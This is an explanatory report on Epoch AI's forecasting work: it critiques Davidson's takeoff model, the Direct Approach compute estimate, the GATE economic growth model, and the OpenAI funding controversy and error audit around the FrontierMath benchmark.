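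Davidson's model does have a ceiling, but for a different reason. Some research tasks need equipment or chips, so he roughly estimates that even unlimited AI researchers could speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold without more equipment. Epoch has made a similar argument about software. Forethought's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrates that argument with a formula in which unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips reach at most about 30 times the current pace. More chips would raise that limit but would not remove the limit Trammell describes, because a team with unlimited chips would still have to run its experiments in sequence.

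Trammell's argument bears on a later paper that Davidson co-wrote, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which used historical evidence to argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell accepts that such evidence is informative but thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, that evidence would reveal little about a ceiling that research has rarely reached.

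He does not claim to know how high the ceiling is, and says researchers have barely studied it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Until someone runs that experiment, his argument is a good reason to put less trust in forecasts of very short takeoffs, but it doesn't show how much longer a takeoff would last.

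### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, the input that mattered most in Davidson's model. They objected that Cotra's six anchors spread her estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that nobody could test such a method before human-level AI arrived. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, uses how well a language model imitates human text to estimate how long a sample an expert would need to tell the model's text from a human's.

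In the Chinchilla scaling law, part of a model's error, or loss, is a constant, *E*, that no model can remove, because nobody can know exactly which word a person will write next. The rest is the divergence, which measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens,

divergence = loss − *E* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. A judge who knows both distributions and reasons perfectly can read a passage one token at a time and update the odds that a model wrote it. If a model did write it, each token raises the logarithm of those odds by the divergence, on average. Starting from even odds,

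tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) ÷ divergence

If the divergence is 0.001 nats per token, the judge needs ln(10)/0.001, or about 2,300 tokens (roughly 1,700 words), to reach odds of ten to one. If the judge stops as soon as the odds reach ten to one either way, some verdicts will be wrong and the average number of tokens needed falls to about 1,900.

People notice less than a perfect judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the result by a "slowdown factor". At a factor of 53, the median in Epoch's forecast, a human expert would need about 122,000 tokens to reach the same odds, about the length of a novel. They assumed that a model could do a job if an expert could not tell its work from a person's over the length the job requires. For science, they used the length of a typical research paper as a guide, about 5,600 tokens.

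Under this formula, the compute required rises steeply with passage length. With Chinchilla's published constants, the divergence falls as compute to the power −0.154, so fooling a judge over a passage ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. The table applies the formula to several cases, all at odds of ten to one.

| Tokens the model must sustain | Judge | Divergence needed (nats per token) | Training compute (FLOP) |
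|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | Perfect | 0.001 | 2 × 10^39 |
| 5,600 (one paper) | Perfect | 0.0004 | 6 × 10^41 |
| 5,600 (one paper) | Human, 53 times slower | 0.022 | 4 × 10^30 |
| 21,000 (midpoint of Epoch's range) | Human, 53 times slower | 0.006 | 2 × 10^34 |

The choice of judge alone changes the requirement for one paper by 11 orders of magnitude. Epoch got the slowdown factor from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The scaling law came from hundreds of training runs, but the result still depends on a guess about human readers that is as uncertain as anything in Cotra's report.

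### From a compute requirement to a median of 2029

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. It treated the requirement as a soft upper limit because a model might transform society without learning to imitate people perfectly. On a logarithmic scale, it reduced the gap between the requirement and 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest training run at the time, to five-sevenths of its size, so that 10^32 became 10^30. It also lowered the probability of requirements near 10^25, because runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

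The resulting forecast put transformative AI at 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch warned that these were not its researchers' overall views and that the model showed only where current trends would lead. The model's projections also leave out the feedback in Davidson's model.

Unlike Cotra's draft, Epoch's forecast came with a dated list of changes. In July 2023 Epoch replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image classifiers. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low compute requirements in a few simulations. In October it revised its growth rates for spending and algorithms, and in January 2024 it stopped calculating dates as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century.

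However, Epoch did not update the whole page. The main text gives the newer range for growth in spending, but the technical specification below it still uses the old range of 34% to 91% a year and the polled rate of algorithmic progress. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the specification would get a different forecast. The main text also wrongly lists one of Chinchilla's constants as 306 instead of DeepMind's figure of 406, though using the wrong value would only roughly halve the compute requirement.

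Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 review by a group that studies AI scenarios, reported a median of 2033 from the interactive version, possibly because it used different settings. The reviewers then changed the most subjective inputs. The median moved to 2057 when they required the model to fool a judge for ten times as long, and to 2076 when they assumed that human judges were only two to five times slower than perfect ones. They considered none of the values they tried wildly implausible.

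The reviewers also tested a correction to the scaling law. In April 2024, Epoch had tried to reproduce DeepMind's Chinchilla result using data points read off a published chart, and found that DeepMind's formula did not fit them. The formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used about 20. Epoch also calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to be as precise as it claimed, and had probably used about 400.

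Epoch's forecasters had found a problem in work by people who trained the models, and Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected constants into the notebook that accompanied the original paper. The notebook used somewhat different assumptions from the interactive version. The median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Under the new constants, fooling a judge for ten times as long takes about 360,000 times as much compute, instead of three million times as much.

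Otherwise, the checks came from Epoch's own staff and people close to its work. Barnett and Besiroglu thanked Davidson, the forecaster Nuño Sempere and four of Epoch's founders and staff. For the interactive forecast, Epoch thanked Daniel Kokotajlo, Carl Shulman and Charlie Giattino, along with its own team. Epoch lists no separate funding for the project.

### Does convincing text mean competent work?

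Barnett and Besiroglu's central assumption is that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be told apart from an expert's. They reason that if the model were worse than the expert, a careful judge could identify it by its mistakes. For example, if a grandmaster can identify a chess program only after 250 moves, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because almost every game ends before then. But a program can also be much better than people, as in Go, and still be easy to tell apart from them, so the method gives an upper limit.

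The chess example works because the moves are the whole task, whereas a scientific paper only reports on the task. The judge sees a description of an experiment and a table of results, so a model that had learned to invent plausible results could pass without being able to run the experiment. If so, the compute requirement would not be an upper limit, because a model could meet it and still be unable to do research.

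The slowdown factor makes this problem worse. It lowers the compute requirement when judges miss differences between human and machine text, whether those are harmless quirks of style or serious mistakes, so a less observant judge produces an earlier forecast for transformative AI. The divergence is also an average over all tokens, and most of a paper is routine prose. A model could match that prose closely and still get the few sentences that contain the discovery wrong.

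Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged other weaknesses. The Chinchilla law describes one kind of model trained on internet text, and they extended it many orders of magnitude beyond the data. They treated language as a process whose statistics stay the same, although a word in a long text may depend on something many pages earlier. They were even less certain about the length of text a model must sustain than about the scaling law, and wrote that nobody had yet tested the method.

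They did propose tests. Volunteers could read a passage one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. Comparing their results with a perfect judge's would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with the amount actually needed to master each game. More than a year later, Convergence Analysis was still calling for better estimates of the slowdown factor and the length a model must sustain.

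Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple later predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting loss, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). A simple power law described the results on several popular tests, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter stayed fixed. This method avoids the imaginary judge, but a forecaster would still have to decide which benchmark score amounts to transformative AI.

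### How far Epoch's own researchers disagreed

The Direct Approach drew several of its inputs from polls of Epoch's staff, whose views on timelines differed widely. In a podcast recorded around May 2025, Epoch's researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared when they expected sustained economic growth of more than 5% a year. Erdil expected it in about 35 years, and Barnett in 10 to 15. Barnett said he had the shortest timelines on Epoch's staff, or close to it, and thought Erdil had the longest. He also said his timelines might differ as much from those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic as from Erdil's.

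Barnett's personal view was thus more cautious than the model he had co-written, though the two do not forecast quite the same thing. He was only 70% to 80% sure that even an AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would push economic growth above 30% a year. A model of compute can estimate when the technology will arrive without predicting its economic effects.

Although they forecast different dates, both expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work done at scale, and both thought people paid too much attention to brilliant scientific reasoning. Erdil's timelines were longer because he thought models had improved much more slowly at planning, adapting and carrying out simple tasks than at mathematics. He argued that evolution has optimized the skills nearly everyone has, so they should be harder for machines to match. In chess, by contrast, computers needed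 about a 100,000-fold increase in compute and software progress combined to go from a club player's level to a world champion's, which suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess.

Erdil's evidence included Anthropic's Claude taking about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox in Epoch's 2026 test suggest that this example quickly became outdated. Attacking Firefox is a narrow programming task and does not show that models have the general competence he had in mind, but it is hard to describe as mere mathematical reasoning.

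Erdil also checked the predictions he had made in a November 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, when his timelines were about ten times longer than Kokotajlo's. He concluded that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics, where he had expected a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to take perhaps twice as long. He gave more weight to his error on revenue. He had thought the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years, and now expected them to do so by 2028 or 2029. He cut his median for an AI able to do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

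The lower end of the revised revenue forecast was still slow. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. Barnett asked Erdil whether someone who keeps shortening his timelines should expect to shorten them again, and should therefore make the whole change now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his timelines often enough to show a bias. He added that before he studied AI, he might have expected growth of 30% a year to be 200 years away.

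## GATE, a model of AI and the whole economy

In 2023, Epoch's researchers reviewed the arguments about how human-level AI would affect the economy. In March 2025 they released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which combines Epoch's account of how compute improves AI with a standard economic model of saving and growth. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and technical progress instead of taking them as inputs. Anyone can change its assumptions and run it on Epoch's website.

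### The 2023 review of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The world economy has recently grown about 3% a year, so this would mean about 30%, the rate Epoch calls explosive. They identified three possible causes:

- **Increasing returns.** Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and a larger workforce also finds more ideas, which raises output again. Extra output no longer leads people to have many more children, but companies could spend it on more AI workers.
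- **A fast-growing workforce.** Companies can add chips much faster than a population can grow, which could bring explosive growth even without increasing returns.
- **Rapid automation.** If AI took over many tasks within a few years, the resulting jump in output would fall within those years.

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed these against nine objections. For example, regulators could restrict AI, or developers could fail to make it do what they intend. Production also needs land, energy and capital, whose supply cannot grow quickly. The two judged that the objections did not rule out explosive growth, but that nobody should be very confident of it. Much depends on whether an input that is slow to expand remains essential to production. Someone who thinks physical work or energy will stay scarce can accept all the review's claims about AI workers and still expect modest growth.

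GATE covers the second and third causes. It leaves out the first by holding productivity outside AI constant.

### How investment becomes compute

In GATE, as Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) describe it in *GATE*, money for AI can buy chips, research on better chips or research on better software. All three increase the world's effective compute *C*:

*C* = *Q* × *S*

*Q* is the number of FLOP that all AI chips can perform in a year. *S* is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The stock of chips grows as companies buy them and shrinks as they wear out:

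change in *Q* per year = *H* × *I* − 0.3 × *Q*

*H* is the compute that a dollar buys, initially 10^18 FLOP a year, based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100. *I* is the value of the new chips at normal prices. The loss of 30% a year comes from a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted about 2.8 years on average.

Chip factories take about two years to build, so buying chips in a hurry costs more than *I*:

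total cost = *Q*/(χ*aH*) × [(1 + *aHI*/*Q*)^χ − 1]

Here *a* is two years and χ, which sets how steeply the cost rises, is 4. With these values, chips cost 1.3 times the normal price if the world's stock grows by a tenth in a year, 3.75 times if it grows by half, and ten times if it doubles.

Research makes chips better according to

growth rate of *H* = θ × *R*^λ ÷ *H*^φ

where *R* is yearly research spending, λ measures how much extra spending helps, φ measures how much harder each improvement makes the next, and θ makes the formula fit current progress. Software follows the same formula with its own constants. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%, however large the budget already is. Trammell's later argument about parallelization applies to this kind of formula.

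GATE starts with software efficiency doubling about once a year, somewhat slower than Epoch's estimate for language models. Progress then slows as chips and software approach their limits, which by default are 100,000 times today's compute per dollar and 10,000 times today's software efficiency.

### How compute automates tasks

Some of the compute trains AI and the rest runs it. Let *M* be the effective compute of the largest training run. Running a model for longer can partly make up for a smaller run, which by default multiplies *M* by up to 316. GATE calls the result the model's capability, *M*′, and uses it to find the share *f* of all work tasks that AI can do:

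*f* = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(*M*′/*M*₀) ÷ log(*M*₁/*M*₀)

In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks until its capability reaches *M*₀, about 10^30.6 FLOP, and all of them at *M*₁, 10^36.5 FLOP. Between the two thresholds, each tenfold increase in capability adds about 15 percentage points. The distance between them follows Davidson's takeoff model, and *M*₁ comes from Cotra's 2020 report, whose estimate started from the human brain.

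The largest run in the model's first year uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Runs have to grow about 230-fold before AI can do anything new.

GATE also calculates how many "digital workers" the remaining compute can run. It ranks tasks from the easiest, *i* = 0, to the hardest, *i* = 1, and assumes that matching one person on task *i* takes at least 10^(15 + 9*i*) FLOP a year. The low end is a guess based on early software for reading printed characters. The high end, 10^24, is an estimate of the brain's computation with a margin added.

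### Why the remaining tasks matter

Digital and human workers are interchangeable on any task that AI can do, so GATE adds them together to get *E*ᵢ, the labour on task *i*. It then combines the tasks into effective labour *E*, and labour and capital into world output *Y*:

*E* = (∫ *E*ᵢ^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ), with *i* running from 0 to 1

*Y* = *A* × *E*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

*K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and *A* is a constant for productivity. Users can add land or other natural resources, which GATE ignores by default. The substitution parameter ρ is always negative, so doing more of one task is a poor replacement for another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free bookkeeping still needs cooks. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect.

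Erdil and colleagues give an example with ρ = −0.5, in which AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks. An infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks add nothing to the integral, and effective labour rises only (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25-fold.

That example keeps people in their old jobs. By default, GATE moves them to the tasks AI cannot do, and automating a share *f* of tasks can then raise output to at most (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1) times what it would be if people did everything. The table gives this maximum for the default ρ and for both ends of the range that Epoch allows.

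| Substitution parameter ρ | 30% of tasks automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (weak bottlenecks) | 8.5× | 64× | 1,000,000× |
| −0.65 (default) | 2.5× | 5.8× | 345× |
| −5 (severe bottlenecks) | 1.5× | 2.3× | 16× |

Once capital has caught up, output rises by the same factor as effective labour. Automating half of all tasks over ten years adds about 19% a year at the default setting and 9% a year with severe bottlenecks. Either would be extraordinary, but neither reaches 30% unless automation goes faster. If people cannot change jobs, the figures in the 50% column halve, and with severe bottlenecks the gain almost disappears.

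At full automation the bottleneck disappears, since digital workers can do every task and companies can keep adding more of them.

### Consuming or investing

GATE has no companies or markets. An imaginary "social planner" runs the world economy for the average household and decides each year how to divide output:

*Y* = consumption + chips + chip research + software research + ordinary capital

The planner tries to make the following total as large as possible over all future years *t*:

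∫ e^(−(β − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *n* is population growth, and β is the rate at which the household discounts the future, 5% a year. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much as before. A household that expects to be rich therefore has a reason to spend now, so the planner invests heavily only if the returns are very large.

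Because no formula gives the best plan directly, the software starts with a guess and improves it step by step using gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. It sets five values for each of the 160 years it simulates, or 800 in all. Epoch AI warns that the search can fail for some settings, and advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists.

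### One dollar round the loop

If the world adds half as many chips in the first year as it already has, chips sell at 3.75 times the normal price. A dollar the planner spends on chips then buys 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP a year, enough for about 270 digital workers on the easiest task. A task of middling difficulty would need about $120 of chips per worker, and the hardest task $3.75 million, if AI could do them. If software reached its limit, the hardest task would need $375 of chips per worker.

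Another 270 workers on the easiest task would add little, because that task is already plentiful. The planner can instead use the compute for training, which produces nothing at first but later lets AI do new tasks. People who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, output rises, and the planner divides the extra output again. If the planner gave AI the same share of output as in the first year, 24 cents of each extra dollar would go back into AI.

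### Growth before full automation

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that with default settings the economy can grow more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. The size of the effect at 30% automation surprised them, and they concluded that Baumol effects are weaker than sceptics suppose.

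They then switched on three optional features that slow growth in the model. The first, an "R&D wedge", makes the planner undervalue research, as companies may when competitors can copy their results. The second gives investors a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. The third keeps every worker in the same job forever. With all three on and AI able to do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the 20th century. It became explosive around full automation.

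This is a useful test, though it is more informative about how fast growth accelerates than about whether it does. GATE assumes that enough compute eventually automates every task, so some acceleration is nearly guaranteed, and investors in the simulations who fear that automation will stall are always wrong.

By default the model also allocates 24% of world output to AI in 2025, about $25 trillion. With the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty, the share falls to about 15%. Epoch AI later summarized the result as over a fifth of yearly output going into AI "even under conditions of uncertainty", which seems inconsistent with the 15% figure unless it refers to a later year or different settings.

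### What is missing

Erdil and colleagues list many omissions, which push the results in different directions. In the model, AI cannot improve technology outside computing, which probably makes growth too slow. The model also assumes that data never runs out, which probably makes automation too fast. Epoch had itself forecast a shortage. The model has no wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can test it against markets. It also ignores new kinds of work and the difference between office and manual tasks. In its launch post, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI admitted that AI would often need robots to replace people, and that leaving robots out produces some unrealistic predictions.

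GATE's most serious gap is its calibration. Erdil and colleagues write that there is very little evidence for many of the key parameters, including the returns to research, the path of automation and ρ. The default ρ comes from a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, but GATE uses it for how easily one task replaces another, which is a different quantity. The table above shows how much the model's results depend on ρ. In January 2026 Epoch AI still described fitting the model to real-world data as further work.

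The paper needed more checking. It gives the default limit on software efficiency as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, and initial spending on software research as both $5 billion and $10 billion a year. The text still contains two notes the authors wrote to themselves about how to finish an appendix.

### What economists said

Andrei Potlogea, an economist who lectures at the University of Edinburgh, helped build GATE, whereas no economist had helped build Davidson's model. He refined GATE's economics and much of its explanation. Erdil started the project and supplied its main ideas, and the other core contributors were Besiroglu, Ho, Sevilla and Barnett. The well-known economists Tyler Cowen, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek gave feedback. The economist Ben Golub and Ryan Greenblatt, who runs experiments on language models at the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote long reviews.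 Greenblatt is the project's clearest link to ML practice. Epoch lists no grant for GATE, so Epoch's general funding presumably paid for the work.

Golub's review, which Epoch AI published in full, is favourable. He thought GATE could appear in a good economics journal, and especially liked its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. His main worry was that ρ stays constant. AI that begins by doing routine work for experts might later supervise or replace them, and he suspected that many of the results would not hold if that happened. He also disliked the idea of accumulating "digital workers", because companies accumulate chips and algorithms and switch the workers on and off as needed.

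The published paper accepts that a constant ρ is too simple and defends "labour accumulation" as a metaphor that keeps the model manageable. Golub also questioned whether society does too little AI research, given the dangers that developers do not bear themselves. Potlogea and Ho later acknowledged that any case for more investment must be weighed against these harms.

Two other economists, Seth Benzell of Chapman University and Andrey Fradkin, were harsher in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, and both put the chance of that at around one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that growth that fast would have to reach nearly every sector, including work like cleaning houses and mining ore by hand. He had commented on GATE during its development and said that Epoch had addressed only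 some of his points.

Benzell objected that GATE uses one number for how well any two tasks replace each other, so it treats trimming hedges and driving a bus the same way as washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin doubted that automating a task always adds much. Software now transcribes their podcast, for example, but without it they would probably have no transcript. Both thought Epoch had modelled chips in great detail but had more or less made up the most important part, the link from compute to automation.

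Some details of Benzell's criticism were unfair. He included the estimate that 10% of tasks are already automated among the "funny numbers that come out from nowhere", but the paper derives it from spending on computers and a study of American jobs. His larger complaint holds, because the paper says that the shape of the automation curve was chosen for convenience.

Potlogea and Ho called the 23% figure extremely unlikely, and Epoch recommends using GATE for broad patterns instead of precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho answered sceptics in general by noting that critics attack the model from both sides. Some AI researchers think it far too cautious, because it leaves no room for AI that rapidly improves its own software while the rest of the economy stays much the same. But criticism from both sides does not show that the model is right on average, since its errors may not cancel out.

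Daron Acemoglu, a prominent economist, expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Potlogea and Ho's better argument is to ask how anyone can be confident that the effect will be so small when adding AI to a standard growth model so often produces a large one. A sceptic's best answer is that AI may never be able to do most tasks, a possibility GATE rules out by assumption.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

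The model's figure for 2025 is $25 trillion. By comparison, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had capital spending of $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. The comparison is rough because these totals leave out other companies and include some spending unrelated to AI.

| | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings, 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
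| GATE with R&D wedge and uncertain investors, 2025 | about $16 trillion | about 15% |
| Four largest US technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | about 0.4% |
| The same companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | about 0.6% |

The model's default figure is about 60 times what the four companies spent. Potlogea and Ho attribute it to the potential value of automating work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion would pay for itself by bringing automation forward six months.

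Potlogea and Ho considered why real investors behave so differently. Companies may keep only a small part of the value they create, but the R&D wedge barely changed the model's first-year investment. Uncertainty about how far automation will go reduced it substantially, but it remained far above actual investment. Investors might also expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits. Potlogea and Ho concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI, but granted that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see.

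The second explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. Investment is one of GATE's few predictions that anyone can already check, and the model overestimates it by a factor of about 40 even with two of its slowing mechanisms turned on. The error also undermines the growth forecasts, since the 23% for 2027 assumes enormous spending in 2025 that never happened.

Actual spending is rising towards the model's figure but is still far below it. If the four companies kept raising their budgets by 77% a year, they would reach $25 trillion around 2032. They would need lenders and shareholders to fund much of that, whereas GATE's planner can put a quarter of the world's output into AI without needing investors to agree.

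## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by OpenAI

The economists who criticized GATE thought Epoch had more or less made up the link between compute and what AI can do. Epoch's databases could not supply that link, because they record inputs such as chips, power, text and better algorithms, and measuring what a model can do requires a benchmark.

By late 2024 the leading models answered over 90% of the questions in GSM-8K and MATH, two widely used mathematics tests, and the standard benchmarks no longer distinguished good models from better ones. Epoch decided to build a much harder benchmark, and OpenAI paid for it. The project gave Epoch money and expertise it had lacked, but Epoch lost the trust of some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

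### Problems a computer can mark

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that they chose mathematics because it requires long chains of exact reasoning and because a computer can check the answers, whereas many other fields need human judges or expensive experiments.

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the benchmark. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not have appeared in a model's training data, and had to have a definite answer, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Answers also had to be large or complicated enough that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. One sample problem requires finding a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure.

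This format makes marking fast, because a program can compare two integers immediately, whereas an expert may need days to check a proof. But the score counts only correct answers, so a model may get credit for an answer it can't prove.

During a test, the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It can use up to a million tokens per problem and must answer once it reaches 660,000. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens, and it reran only some of the recent models with the new limit.

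Epoch sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. To finish Tier 4, Epoch invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat in 2025. Each had to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Research in Poland (2025) reported that, according to participants, no mathematician could solve all 50 problems in the set.

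Other experts reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed again, found errors in about 1 in 20, and judged this rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks.

At launch, Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at some of the hardest, thought that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take a graduate student's knowledge combined with AI and algebra software.

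### What the mathematicians knew

Epoch launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. The contract required Epoch to get permission before naming OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked before the launch but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and the model's FrontierMath score.

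About seven hours before that announcement, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 LessWrong post, worked out this timing and brought the matter to wide attention. The new sentence did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them. Readers had good reason to assume that no AI company had access, since Ars Technica had reported in November that Epoch kept the problems unpublished to stop companies from training on them.

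Epoch also had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and agree not to email the problems or put them in online editors. It told some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, without naming it, and told others nothing about the funding. If they had known the funder was OpenAI, some might have refused the work or asked for more money. One commenter pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a company.

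Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in the comments under the post. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the deal, and that the contract had specifically prevented it from disclosing who was paying and what data they could see. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, however, says the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and its access to the problems. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and it alone is responsible for not doing so.

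OpenAI had extensive access. The table uses figures from *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which Epoch AI published before correcting the benchmark in June 2026.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the original set | 300 | 50 |
| Problems Epoch kept private | 290 | 48 |
| Private problems OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |

The withheld solutions let Epoch test whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose answers the company has. This safeguard did not yet exist in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI had the whole dataset at that point and had promised only verbally not to train on it. Besiroglu's apology described a held-out set as if it were ready, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it.

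Several commenters thought the promise covered too little, because a company with the problems could test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever designs raised the score, without training on any of the answers. Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is easier to believe for o3 than it would be for later models, because OpenAI had received the problems only a few months before it announced o3.

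Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Mathematicians discussed it in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One suggested that they build open benchmarks without confidentiality agreements, and another mentioned that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was creating his own.

Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin, and to disclose both publicly. It has since disclosed, for example, that xAI paid for the evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement for that work.

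### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

At the December event, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing models scored below 2% and that o3 could score over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computation to answer each question. On 18 April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's result and Epoch's. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software, may have let it compute for longer, and used 180 problems where Epoch used 290. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the released model differed from the one in the demonstration because the company had optimized it for cost and everyday usefulness.

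The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 45, o3 would have scored about 16% even if it had failed every new problem, or 12% if Epoch had made ten of the 45 public and excluded them. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, its software or its computing budget.

The results OpenAI published in December did include a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. But the livestream featured the higher score, and a forecaster who recorded 25% for o3 in a chart of progress would have overstated the ability of the model customers could buy. Epoch's test corrected that figure, and it is good evidence of Epoch's editorial independence, because the result embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark.

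### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch had been fixing individual mistakes for some time. In January 2026 it found that two Tier 4 problems had unfairly lowered some models' scores, one because of a fault in the marking program and the other because of its wording. It also found an error in a public sample problem. Several models had answered the problem correctly as written but were marked wrong.

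In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked these, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the details:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
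| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final rate was more than eight times Epoch's estimate at launch. The second reviews in 2024 covered only a sample, and a reviewer who does not spend days solving a problem can easily miss a mistake that changes its answer. By 2026, AI models were good enough at mathematics to do much of that checking, and they helped find the benchmark's errors.

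Epoch ran the audit, and OpenAI appears to have paid for at least part of it, since Epoch lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for the company. Coefficient Giving had also made a small grant for improving the benchmark a year earlier. OpenAI had a stake in the outcome because wrong answer keys lowered its models' scores, though they lowered its competitors' scores too. Stewart reported that all the models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first.

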